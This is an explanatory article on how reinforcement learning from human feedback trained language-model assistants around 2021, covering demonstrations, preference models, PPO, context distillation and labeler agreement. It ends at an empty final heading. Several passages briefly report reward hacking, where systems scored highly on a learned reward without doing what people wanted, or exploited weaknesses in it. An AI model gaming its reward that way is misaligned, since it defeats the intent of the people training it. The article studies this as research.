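# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for language model assistants in 2021: how it worked, what it cost and where it fell short

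## What the method is and who was using it by 2021

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system to maximise a score given by a second model, which has learned how to score from people's judgements. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it in 2017 on video games and simulated robots. By 2021 OpenAI and a newer company, Anthropic, were using the method, or building parts of it, to turn language models into assistants that answer questions, draft text and carry out written instructions.

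### From predicting text to following instructions

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one), given the tokens before it. It generates text by drawing one token at a time from these probabilities. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers use a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust the network's parameters to make the tokens that came next in that text more probable. The largest version of GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters.

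Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. When they asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories. This is a reasonable prediction, since one writing exercise often follows another on a page, but it doesn't give the user a story. Ouyang and colleagues picked this prompt because it shows the fault well, and they noted that GPT-3 could do such tasks with more careful prompting. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) accordingly describes the further training as something that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had.

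Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the system takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and is adjusted to make highly rewarded actions more likely, so it needs no example answers to copy. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. A language model is already a policy because it gives a probability, π(y|x), to every possible response y to a prompt x. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) states the goal as maximising the expected value of r(x, y), where x is drawn from a stock of prompts, y is sampled from the policy, and r is the reward. This reward is hard to define because, unlike the score in a game, the tact of a letter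 or the quality of a summary can't be calculated with a formula.

RLHF replaces the missing formula with a model of people's choices. Developers collect prompts and pay people, called labelers, to write example answers, or demonstrations. They fine-tune the pretrained model on these demonstrations, then sample several responses to each prompt. Labelers judge which response is better, and developers use these judgements, called comparisons, to train a preference model (OpenAI's papers call it a reward model). The preference model gives any response a single number, which is higher for responses that people tend to prefer. The fine-tuned language model then becomes the policy. It responds to prompts, the preference model scores the responses, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy to raise the scores. Developers also subtract a KL penalty from the reward.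 This penalty grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the reference model, a fixed copy of the starting model. Developers can then gather comparisons on the new policy's responses and repeat the preference model and PPO training.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reproduces a Reddit post in which a young man requests tips for a date at the beach. One model summarized the post as a question about what to bring to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago. Another model's summary adds that this is his first date ever, that they are cycling there and that he is nervous. Suppose the preference model scored the two summaries at 0.4 and 1.2, and a labeler then chose the second. The gap of 0.8 corresponds to a predicted probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or about 69%, that a person would make that choice. Training on the labeler's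 answer widens the gap slightly. Later the policy summarizes another post. If the preference model's score for that summary is higher than the training algorithm predicted, PPO makes the summary's tokens slightly more probable.

The method saves human labor because no person reads that last summary. Ziegler and colleagues trained their policies on 2 million scored responses, while their labelers made 5,000 choices for the simpler tasks and 60,000 for the harder ones.

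### From simulated robots to assistants

Researchers had experimented with learning from human ratings for years before 2017, mostly on small problems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues set out to use it with large neural networks, which need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone could pay a person to supervise. Their contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the better clip, usually within five seconds. A network learned to predict these choices and supplied the reward. With feedback on less than 1% of its experience, the system learned to play Atari games and move simulated robots, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach it a backflip. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons during training and found that this stopped the system from exploiting weaknesses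 in the learned reward.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined comparisons with demonstrations by expert players. Their system beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. They also found cases of reward hacking, in which the system scores highly on the learned reward without doing what people wanted.

Ziegler and colleagues brought the method to pretrained language models in September 2019, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. On tasks of style, such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone, 5,000 comparisons produced a model whose text people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summarising, where the models became what the researchers called "smart copiers", lifting whole sentences from the source. Labelers preferred these summaries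 to human-written ones, but not to the first three sentences of the article. The researchers suspected that some labelers checked accuracy by looking for copied sentences, which would have trained the models to copy.

A year later Stiennon and colleagues returned to summaries with larger models, of up to 6.7 billion parameters, and put much more effort into instructing their labelers and checking how often the labelers agreed with the researchers. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the Reddit authors' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Length explains part of such gaps, since the policies had learned to write longer summaries, but most of the advantage remained after Stiennon and colleagues corrected for it.

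In 2021 OpenAI applied human feedback to two harder tasks: summarising entire books, and answering questions with the help of internet search, in a system called WebGPT. It was also working on a general assistant, InstructGPT. In January 2021 it deployed an early version on its API, the service through which customers send prompts to its models. According to Ouyang and colleagues, that version had been trained only on demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. Its users' prompts were then used to train later versions. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on the API on 27 January 2022, after more than a year in beta, and published the research paper with the full procedure in March. OpenAI stated in a footnote that the deployed models used the same feedback data as the models in the paper but a "similar but slightly different training method", which it later described as supervised fine-tuning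 on demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had given the top mark.

Anthropic's first paper on the subject, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), appeared in December 2021. Its assistant was a language model of up to 52 billion parameters, given a prompt of 14 invented conversations, 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant behaves well. Askell and colleagues also trained preference models on several existing datasets and discussed using them later as a source of reward, but they reported no policy trained by reinforcement learning. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) followed in April 2022 and described assistants trained with the full method, including reinforcement learning. In the last phase, Bai and colleagues trained new preference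 models and policies roughly every week. They used no demonstrations from labelers and started from a model trained to respond as if it had been given a prompt like the one from December.

Bai and colleagues observed that the developers of LaMDA, a dialogue model from Google, collected absolute ratings from people instead of comparisons and used supervised learning throughout. Very few groups used RLHF for general assistants in 2021, and most of their work became public only in the first months of 2022.

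### Helpful, honest and harmless

A labeler who has to pick the better of two answers needs some idea of what better means. Askell and colleagues proposed three words. They call an AI system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless, and they spell the terms out roughly like this:

- A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, as concisely as it can, asks for details it lacks, and redirects an ill-informed request. Someone who wants to build a website in assembly language should hear of a better way.
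- An honest assistant gives accurate information and expresses the right degree of confidence, so that it is correct 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure. It is also honest about its own abilities and knowledge. Imitating the manner of a modest expert does not count.
- A harmless assistant is not offensive or discriminatory, politely refuses to aid dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and takes care when its advice could have serious consequences.

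Askell and colleagues chose the words "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" partly because they are easy to remember. They conceded that all three are somewhat subjective, that people and cultures differ over what counts as harm, and that the criteria can conflict. For example, an honest answer may hurt the feelings of the person who asked. Askell and colleagues thought this kind of conflict might be superficial, because honesty and harmlessness both matter for serving the person's interests, which can in principle settle the question. They saw no such solution when two people's interests conflict, as when helping one user build a bomb would harm others. They considered it very likely that no single system could be maximally aligned with any two different people.

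The projects handled the conflict in different ways. Ouyang and colleagues, who adopted a similar framework, told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harm, and mostly let their workers interpret the terms themselves. Applying the definition therefore required labelers' judgement and could not be left to a program.

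### Why comparisons

Imitation is simpler because it needs no preference model or reinforcement learning, but it requires someone to demonstrate the behaviour. Christiano and colleagues argued that people can often recognise behaviour they cannot demonstrate. For example, hardly anyone could make a robot with many joints and a non-human body do a backflip, but anyone can see which of two attempts came closer.

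That argument is weaker for summaries, which people can write, but Stiennon and colleagues gave other reasons. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to match the demonstrator's tokens, so it does not distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as a different synonym. It also pushes the model to reproduce every demonstration, including the poor ones. Finally, the model trains on human text but must continue from its own text when it writes, and small departures from the text it trained on can degrade the result.

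A hand-written metric needs no labelers, but it requires a formula for quality, which is what was missing in the first place. ROUGE, the standard automatic measure for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one, and critics had shown that it tracks human opinion poorly. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised summaries for ROUGE and for their preference model, people judged the summaries optimised for the preference model to be better. Christiano and colleagues had similarly argued that a simple reward for a robot cleaning a table will often produce behaviour that satisfies the reward but leaves the person dissatisfied.

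Labelers could also have scored each answer. Ziegler and colleagues tried this in early experiments, but found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. In their tests on artificial tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Bai and colleagues argued more generally that human feedback has an advantage where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise.

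Askell and colleagues tested how far the advantage over imitation extends. They trained models of many sizes on the same data, either to imitate the good example in each pair or to score it above the bad one, and measured how well each model then picked out good answers. The preference models did much better than the imitators on tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as summarising, but only about as well where an answer is right or wrong, such as writing code that must pass tests. Askell and colleagues suggested that this is because an imitator must either train on only the best examples, which are few, or learn to copy many mediocre ones, whereas a preference model can learn from both. Most of what people ask of an assistant can be done better or worse, rather than just right or wrong. The experiment measured how well models recognise good answers, so the researchers could only predict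 that a policy trained on the preference models' scores would write better ones.

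## The starting model: prompts and written demonstrations

Developers began with a model that already behaved roughly like an assistant, because a pretrained model might answer a request for a story with three more requests. If both responses miss the point, a labeler's choice between them reveals little about what a good answer looks like. Developers also used this starting model for several purposes. In the summarising work of Stiennon and colleagues, a supervised model wrote the first summaries for labelers to compare, provided the initial parameters of the preference model and the policy, and served as the reference model for the KL penalty.

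In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) wanted GPT-3 to research questions in a browser by issuing text commands that run a search, follow a link or quote a passage. A pretrained model hasn't learned the format of these commands, so it could not have produced any answers to compare. The researchers therefore first recorded people using the browser and trained the model to issue the same commands. The procedure in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) also starts with demonstrations.

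Demonstrations are optional. Ziegler and colleagues had earlier started reinforcement learning directly from a language model. For general assistants, Anthropic made its starting model with a prompt, while OpenAI used demonstrations.

### Anthropic's prompt and context distillation

Two of the Anthropic researchers wrote the prompt's 14 conversations ad hoc, before the team had built any tests. In each one, a person asks for help and the assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. When a new request follows these conversations, the most probable continuation is a similar reply. None of the conversations shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet Askell and colleagues observed that prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour. On about 200 test comparisons that the team wrote, larger models made better use of the prompt, even in the harm category.

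The prompt takes a lot of computation because the model has to process all 4,600 words with every request. It also fills most of the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Anthropic's models had a window of 8,192 tokens, and the prompt left only about 1,500 tokens free.

Fine-tuning the model on the 14 conversations would remove the need for the prompt, but it has a different effect from prompting, which Askell and colleagues illustrated with counting. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its context gives a very high probability to 64 as the next number. A model fine-tuned on that list and then given an empty page does not start with 64, because it has learned that texts tend to look like the list, which starts with 1. Models fine-tuned for long enough predicted the next number with very high confidence once a sequence was under way, but they never learned to open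 with 64 and 65. In the paper's notation, a prompt C gives the conditional distribution P(X|C), the probability of a text X given that C came before it. Fine-tuning on C changes P(X), the probability of X with nothing before it, so that texts resembling C become more likely.

Context distillation trains a model to behave without the prompt as the original model behaves with it. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

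L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

p₀ is the initial model, C is the fixed prompt, X is text from a large corpus, and p_θ is the model in training, which receives X but not C. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is also used in the KL penalty. For distributions p and q, it is the sum of p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)) over all outcomes x, and it is zero only when p and q are identical. In the counting example, a distilled model would learn to start with 64, because the original model predicts 64 when it is given the list.

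Askell and colleagues placed the prompt in front of text samples, half of them generic pretraining data and half questions and answers from Stack Exchange. They ran the 52-billion-parameter model over this text and stored its 50 most probable next tokens at each position, with their probabilities. They then fine-tuned models of every size to match these probabilities, treating all other tokens as a single 51st category. The smaller models therefore learned from the largest model's predictions with the prompt, not from their own.

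The distilled models did about as well as prompted ones on many of the tests, and better than models fine-tuned directly on the conversations. Their advantage over the fine-tuned models shrank considerably when the researchers put two short example conversations before each test question. Contractors who chatted with both prompted and distilled models preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation made the model slightly worse. The distilled 52-billion-parameter model was the only one Bai and colleagues had at the start of their project, and it wrote all the responses in their first set of comparisons. They described their method as having no supervised stage because they considered distillation much closer to prompting than to supervised training.

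Askell and colleagues also measured toxicity, meaning rude or abusive text. They took 1,000 sentence openings from a public test set, half of them toxic, sampled 25 continuations of each and scored them with an automatic detector. Without the prompt, toxicity rose steadily with model size. Prompting and distillation both reduced it significantly for the non-toxic openings. For the toxic openings, the reduction grew with model size, and the larger drop appeared only at about 12 billion parameters, so an experiment on small models would not have shown most of the benefit. The prompt also made small models worse at coding and large models better.

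The toxicity experiment can't separate the effect of the 14 conversations from the effect of asking for non-toxic text. For the prompted and distilled models, Askell and colleagues wrapped each opening in a request for a "non-toxic" completion and began the assistant's reply with a promise to provide one. The plain models received only the opening. They also warned that automatic toxicity detectors have known faults, including biased labels for text about some minorities, and that methods designed specifically to reduce toxicity achieve much larger reductions.

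They did not expect prompts to be enough for alignment. A prompted model imitates the kind of text it trained on, and may do no better than the best of that text. It can also seem honest without being honest, for example by implying that it can book a flight.

### Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations

Ouyang and colleagues compared prompting GPT-3 with fine-tuning it on demonstrations. To find a good prompt, two of them spent an hour each writing candidates, and the team kept the one whose outputs the preference model scored highest. Labelers clearly preferred GPT-3 with this prompt to GPT-3 without it, and they preferred the fine-tuned model to both.

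OpenAI's customers rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, so labelers had to write most of the early prompts for demonstrations themselves. These prompts were arbitrary tasks, instructions with several worked examples, or tasks based on uses that people had described when applying for API access. For each prompt, the labeler worked out what its writer wanted and wrote a response. The responses were usually short, with a median of 18 tokens for labeler-written prompts and 39 for customers' prompts. In WebGPT, a demonstration was the series of commands that a person issued while looking for an answer.

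For a prompt x and a demonstration y, the loss in supervised fine-tuning is

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The model predicts each token of the demonstration from the prompt and the demonstrator's earlier tokens, and the loss is high when it gives the actual token a low probability. Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. They used batches of 32 examples for the smaller models and 8 for the largest, and gradually lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its initial value.

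Ouyang and colleagues trained for sixteen epochs, although validation loss, the loss on examples held out of training, worsened after the first. Developers normally stop training when validation loss begins to rise, because the model is then fitting peculiarities of its training data. But the models' outputs kept improving with more epochs, according to both labelers' ratings and the preference model's scores.

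The paper doesn't explain this result, but a likely reason is that validation loss depends on the probability the model assigns to the exact words of an unseen demonstration, while labelers see only what the model writes. Suppose two words would work equally well at some point in an answer, a third would be clumsy, and demonstrators use each good word half the time. After one epoch, the model assigns 45% to each good word and 10% to the clumsy one, for an average loss of 0.80. After many epochs, it assigns them 94%, 5% and 1%. The average loss nearly doubles, to 1.53, because the model now assigns only 5% to a word that demonstrators use half the time. But it writes the clumsy word once in a hundred times instead of once in ten, so a reader would find its answers better.

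Ouyang and colleagues chose their final supervised models by the preference model's score because they had found that it predicted people's preferences better than validation loss did. The steps of RLHF are therefore not fully separate, since a preference model trained on comparisons helped to select the supervised model.

The policy in the reinforcement learning stage started from a different supervised model, which also served as the reference model. Ouyang and colleagues trained it for only two epochs, mixed in 10% pretraining data because it helped the later PPO training, and selected for low loss on both the demonstrations and the pretraining text. The "SFT" model they compare with InstructGPT is the 16-epoch one, so the difference between the two isn't purely the effect of adding reinforcement learning.

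### Where imitation breaks down

In the loss formula, only the probability of the demonstrator's token counts, so imitation does not distinguish serious errors from trivial ones. The Reddit user with the date at the beach summarized his own post as "going to the beach, terrified". If a model gives "beach" a probability of 50%, its loss on that word is 0.69 whether the other 50% goes to "seaside", which a reader would hardly notice, or to "cinema", which would get the story wrong.

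Imitation also copies poor examples, as Stiennon and colleagues found with CNN/DM, a standard collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles with human-written summaries. Researchers routinely trained models to imitate these reference summaries. When labelers rated overall quality from 1 to 7, the references averaged 5.54, while simply copying the first three sentences of the article averaged 6.23. Length accounts for much of the gap, since the three sentences were about 50% longer and covered more. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that at equal length they would have scored 5.68, still slightly above the references. By that estimate, a model that imitated the references perfectly would do no better than a program that copies the start of each article, even after adjusting for length.

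To check for labeler errors, the researchers read 143 of these judgements. In 20 of them the labeler had rated the opening sentences at least three points higher, and the explanations made sense. Thirteen of the 20 reference summaries left out a key point of the article, and ten contained information that was not in the article, which a labeler could only treat as invented. Both faults probably arose because the summaries were "highlights" from the news sites, often written for someone who had already read the headline, and the dataset does not include headlines. A model that learns from these summaries is trained to omit key points and to add facts it has no source for.

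Evaluators of the same material in *Ranking Sentences for Extractive Summarization with Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reached a different verdict, ranking the human-written summaries best overall, ahead of a baseline that used the opening of the article. The ranking of the references therefore depends on who judges them and by what criteria, but the references do have the omissions and unsupported facts that Stiennon and colleagues counted.

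A model trained by imitation can sometimes do better than its examples. Labelers gave an average score of 5.92 to summaries from T5, a Google model trained on the CNN/DM reference summaries, which was higher than their score for the references. T5 copied much more from the articles than the human writers did, and copying scored well on this dataset. OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter model, trained on the same references, scored 5.40. Nakano and colleagues thought that a model trained only by imitation might do somewhat better than its demonstrators by being less erratic, but was unlikely to go far beyond human performance.

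The case against imitation is also incomplete because Stiennon and colleagues did not test their method against imitation of high-quality demonstrations. They spent thousands of hours of labelers' time on comparisons and acknowledged that a fair test would have spent similar time on such demonstrations, but they considered this too expensive. Their supervised models learned instead from summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts. The results therefore show that training on comparisons beats imitating ordinary examples, but not how well imitating excellent ones would have worked.

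### Public datasets in place of demonstrations

Much cheaper examples were available by 2021. FLAN and T0 are large compilations of public datasets for tasks such as classification, question answering and translation, with a written instruction added to each task. Several groups had found that fine-tuning on such compilations makes a model better at tasks it has not seen. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each, and kept the versions that their preference model scored highest.

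On prompts from OpenAI's customers, the T0 and FLAN versions did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with a good prompt. Both did worse than the model trained on labelers' demonstrations, which had learned from only about 13,000 prompts. Against that model, the T0 version won 26.8% of comparisons, the FLAN version 29.8% and InstructGPT 73.4%. In direct comparisons, labelers preferred InstructGPT to the T0 version 79% of the time and to the FLAN version 78% of the time.

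Ouyang and colleagues attributed the difference to the choice of tasks. Public datasets mostly contain tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The researchers also thought it was hard for public datasets to match the variety of real users' requests. The test favoured the demonstrations because its prompts came from the same service as some of the training prompts, though from different customers. It measured how well the models served OpenAI's users. Ouyang and colleagues expected the most broadly capable model to be one trained on both kinds of data.

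Training on instructions and answers has since become standard practice in many language-model pipelines, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method. The textbook calls this stage instruction fine-tuning or supervised fine-tuning and lists FLAN and T0 among the work that established it.

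## Collecting human comparisons

Once a model makes a reasonable attempt at most requests, labelers can start comparing its responses. The projects differed in where the prompts came from, which models responded, what the labelers saw and which of the labelers' choices the developers kept. These differences affected what the preference models could learn.

### From prompt to database

Stiennon and colleagues took their prompts from Reddit, keeping only posts from forums that a general reader could follow. About two thirds of the posts concerned relationships. For InstructGPT, customers supplied about four fifths of the prompts for comparisons, and labelers wrote the rest. Customers typed theirs into the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, where a recurring notice warned them that OpenAI might train on what they entered. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared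 a long opening with another prompt, took no more than about 200 from any one customer, and filtered out personal information. Over 96% of their data was in English. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers make up their own requests as they chatted with the models.

The responses came from whatever models the researchers had at the time. Stiennon and colleagues admitted that they had no systematic plan and chose what seemed best as they went along. In about 44% of the comparisons that trained their final preference models, one of the two summaries was the Reddit user's own. In about 41%, the same model had written both. The rest compared summaries from different models, including policies trained with reinforcement learning and best-of-N systems, which sample N responses and keep the one that the preference model scores highest. Ouyang and colleagues took most responses from their supervised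 models and some from PPO policies. Bai and colleagues moved from their distilled model to best-of-N, usually with 16 samples, and then to a series of policies trained with RLHF. They often ran several policies at once, so the same choices trained the next model and showed which current model people liked best.

Stiennon and colleagues printed one randomly chosen pair of summaries to show how hard the task was. In the original post, a dog owner writes that the usual flea treatments have failed and only a drug called Comfortis has worked. The owner has read that some dogs react badly to it and asks what other people use. In Summary A, fleas are becoming resistant to most products, "including Comfortis", and the owner wants something lasting that won't harm the dogs. In Summary B, nothing has worked, Comfortis is not a long-term solution, and the owner wants information about it. Summary A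 is wrong about Comfortis but conveys the owner's worry about side effects. Summary B omits that worry but keeps the owner's question about the drug.

A labeler first read the two summaries without the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean. Stiennon and colleagues found that this exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story might miss. The labeler then compared the summaries on a 9-point scale, from confident that summary A was better to confident that summary B was better. The instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the post's purpose, brevity and matching the post's style. They gave no fixed rule for weighing these qualities against each other, and said labelers would learn how to do so through practice and feedback. The researchers stored the position on the scale but trained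 the preference model only on which summary the labeler had chosen.

Anthropic's labelers worked in a chat window. After each message from the worker, the window showed two responses, and the conversation continued from the one the worker picked. A typical conversation gave about four comparisons. When Askell and colleagues used this window to compare models, they randomised the position of each model's response in case people favoured one side. They also slowed the faster model's text to match the slower one's, to make it harder to guess which was which.

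Bai and colleagues asked workers to choose the more helpful and honest response. They told workers that "lying isn't helpful", but did not expect them to check many facts. Workers also indicated how strongly they preferred their choice. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons with the weakest preference, so their data contains no ties, and gave all the others equal weight. In separate conversations, they asked workers to provoke harmful behaviour and pick the more harmful response each time. This let workers test how harmfully a model would behave, but it also made the conversations worse as they went on. Bai and colleagues later concluded that this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to continue from the better response.

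For InstructGPT, each labeler was shown between four and nine responses to the same prompt. The labeler gave each response an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made up facts or gave harmful advice, then ranked all the responses. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged labelers to tie responses of similar quality, and left tied pairs out of the training data.

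Ranking saves time because each response takes part in several comparisons. K responses form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Labelers who judged those 36 pairs separately would have to read 72 responses and the prompt 36 times, while a labeler who ranks all nine responses reads each of them and the prompt once. Ziegler and colleagues had used a simpler version of this method, asking labelers to pick the best of four responses, but that choice settles only three of the six pairs, those between the winner and each of the others.

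Ranking nine responses produces 36 pairs, but these provide less information than 36 separate judgements. If a labeler puts A above B and B above C, the pair of A and C adds nothing, because A must be above C. A labeler who chooses pairs well can sort nine responses with at most 19 comparisons. All 36 pairs also depend on one person's reading of one prompt.

### When labelers reward the wrong thing

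Ziegler and colleagues hired their labelers through Scale AI, a data-labeling company. The instructions for summaries told labelers to penalize information that was not in the text, but did not mention copying. The resulting models were "smart copiers" that copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news, which worried the researchers.

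Copying made the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, and 26 of the policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries made only statements that the source supported, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained by imitation. But they did not think accuracy could explain why people ranked copied sentences above summaries written by humans. They concluded that the labelers were evaluating something different from the quality the researchers wanted the model to learn. Labelers may have worked quickly by checking mainly for copied sentences, a shortcut that the researchers had failed to detect and penalise.

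Scale AI checked its freelancers' work with hidden test questions. A few trusted labelers answered a large set of questions, and Scale AI mixed the ones they agreed on into the freelancers' work. It removed freelancers who did badly. But the test questions used text from the original model, so they began to look different from the real work as training changed the policy's writing. Such tests also can't detect a shortcut that the trusted labelers take themselves.

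After the project, two of the researchers labeled 100 questions for each of two tasks and compared their choices with the labelers'. Each question had four responses to choose from, so two people picking at random would agree 25% of the time. On the task of continuing a story cheerfully, a researcher and a labeler agreed 44% of the time, and two labelers agreed 38% of the time. On Reddit summaries, the figures were 38% and 46%. The labelers may have agreed with one another more often on the summaries because they shared a shortcut, but the sample is small enough that the gap could be chance.

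The researchers agreed with each other only 62% and 61% of the time, so careless labelers were not the whole problem. Every summary in a comparison might have a fault, and honest people differ over which fault is worst. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking labelers to describe what is wrong with a summary or to correct it. People who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that each fault is real.

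They blamed much of the poor quality control on collecting data online, while the policy was still training. Labelers judged text from the current policy, and the system retrained the preference model 19 times. Training paused whenever labels ran short, so Scale AI had to return them quickly. By the time Scale AI identified a poor worker, that worker's choices might already have influenced the preference model. The system was also hard to debug, because an error in any part could stop the whole run.

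In one run, a change to the code reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model learned to write fluent text of the kind labelers liked least. The instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested giving labelers a way to halt training, like the cord that workers in Toyota's factories can pull to stop the production line.

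Fresh comparisons were still useful. Labelers preferred summaries from the policy trained online, by roughly two to one, over those from a policy trained only on comparisons of the original model's text. Ziegler and colleagues therefore proposed collecting comparisons in batches. Developers gather a batch, train the preference model, keep it fixed while they train the policy, and gather another batch using the new policy's responses. Labelers can take longer over each batch, and researchers have time to check the work before using it. Stiennon and colleagues adopted this approach. Bai and colleagues called their procedure "online", but they updated their models about once a week, so it was closer to batch collection than to the continuous system of 2019.

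### Closer supervision

Stiennon and colleagues wanted their labelers to judge summaries as the researchers did. They first compared many summaries themselves. Then they hired a few labelers, discussed their disagreements with them, and used these discussions to write instructions for a larger group. New labelers were paid to train on a shared set of summaries. For some of these, the website immediately showed which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the labelers who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

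The researchers paid labelers by the hour, so labelers did not earn more by rushing. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a pool that other labelers also answered. The researchers used these shared questions as a rough measure of each person's work, and showed labelers the cases on which they had disagreed. Labelers could ask questions and discuss difficult pairs in a chat room. The researchers also held office hours and sometimes talked through disagreements in video calls. They dismissed the labelers who performed worst.

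Labelers' standards can also shift over a long project as they gain practice or see better summaries. Ziegler and colleagues had noticed this in an early version of their task, in which labelers scored each response from 1 to 10 and adjusted their scoring as the policy changed. To detect such a shift, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons in most batches between a summary from their supervised model and one written by a Reddit user. Neither source changed during the project, so if labelers had begun to choose the model's summary more or less often, their standards would probably have shifted. They chose it at a roughly constant rate.

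All this took a great deal of the researchers' time, and it made the labelers' judgements resemble the researchers' own. Stiennon and colleagues were comfortable with that aim for short summaries. But they wrote that researchers' labels are probably not the right standard for tasks where people disagree about what a model should do, and that developers should hire labelers from the groups the technology affects.

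### How often people agreed

When comparing pairs of summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so labelers matched the researchers about as well as the researchers matched one another. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that labelers and researchers agreed 73% of the time across the whole training set.

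Agreement varied with the labeler and the pair. The least proficient labelers reached about 65% on the hardest pairs, in which both summaries came from the same reinforcement learning policy. The most proficient reached about 85% on the easiest pairs, which compared a supervised model's summary with a Reddit user's. Developers need comparisons within a single trained policy to improve it further, so the most useful labels can also be the noisiest. The researchers' agreement with one another also varied with the pair, from about 65% to 80%, and rose to about 95% when they had discussed the pairs.

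When three labelers judged the same pair, their majority choice agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeler. If the researchers were always right and the labelers made mistakes independently, the majority would have been right 81% of the time. The smaller gain suggests that labelers tended to make the same mistakes, or that the researchers' own answers varied. Stiennon and colleagues still usually collected only one judgement per pair, because they could get judgements on three different pairs for the same cost.

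They also tried removing doubtful data. For each labeler, they found the confidence level above which they expected the labeler to agree with the researchers 80% of the time. Judgements below that level improved the preference model less than more confident ones, but leaving them out made the model worse. Leaving out judgements from the workers who agreed least with the others did not help either. A noisy judgement still contains some information if it is right more often than wrong.

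Bai and colleagues did not select workers by agreement at all. They recruited US workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and looked closely at the 20 or so who had produced about 80% of the data. They kept those who wrote varied and sophisticated conversations, because they expected good writers to be good judges too, and later hired more people through the freelancing site Upwork. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as worthwhile as a smaller, carefully checked dataset. When they measured agreement afterwards, researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues called this poor compared with OpenAI's results, but open conversation gives people more to disagree about than the short summaries of single posts that OpenAI used.

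Ouyang and colleagues reported that their training labelers, who had passed a screening test, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A held-out group, who had not taken the test and produced no training data, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. Screening therefore did not produce a group with unusually high agreement. High agreement also does not prove that the judgements are good, since people who use the same shortcut will agree with each other.

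### Telling strong models apart

Labelers also have to notice a difference before they can prefer one response over another. Askell and colleagues collected about 6,000 comparisons between prompted models of different sizes and converted the results to Elo scores, the system used to rate chess players. A lead of 100 points means people prefer the higher-rated model 64% of the time. Scores rose steadily as model size multiplied from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, but hardly changed between 13 billion and 52 billion.

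Askell and colleagues did not believe that the two largest models were equally capable. They attributed the plateau to the workers, who had received only simple instructions and had an implicit incentive to finish quickly. That is plausible, since someone in a hurry may miss an error in one of two fluent answers. But the same result would appear if most of the workers' requests were easy enough for the 13-billion-parameter model to handle well. Repeating the comparison with harder requests, or with trained workers paid by the hour, would help distinguish the two explanations. If Askell and colleagues are right, then because a preference model can't learn a distinction that is missing from its data, improving the models further will require better labelers.

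### Whose judgement the data recorded

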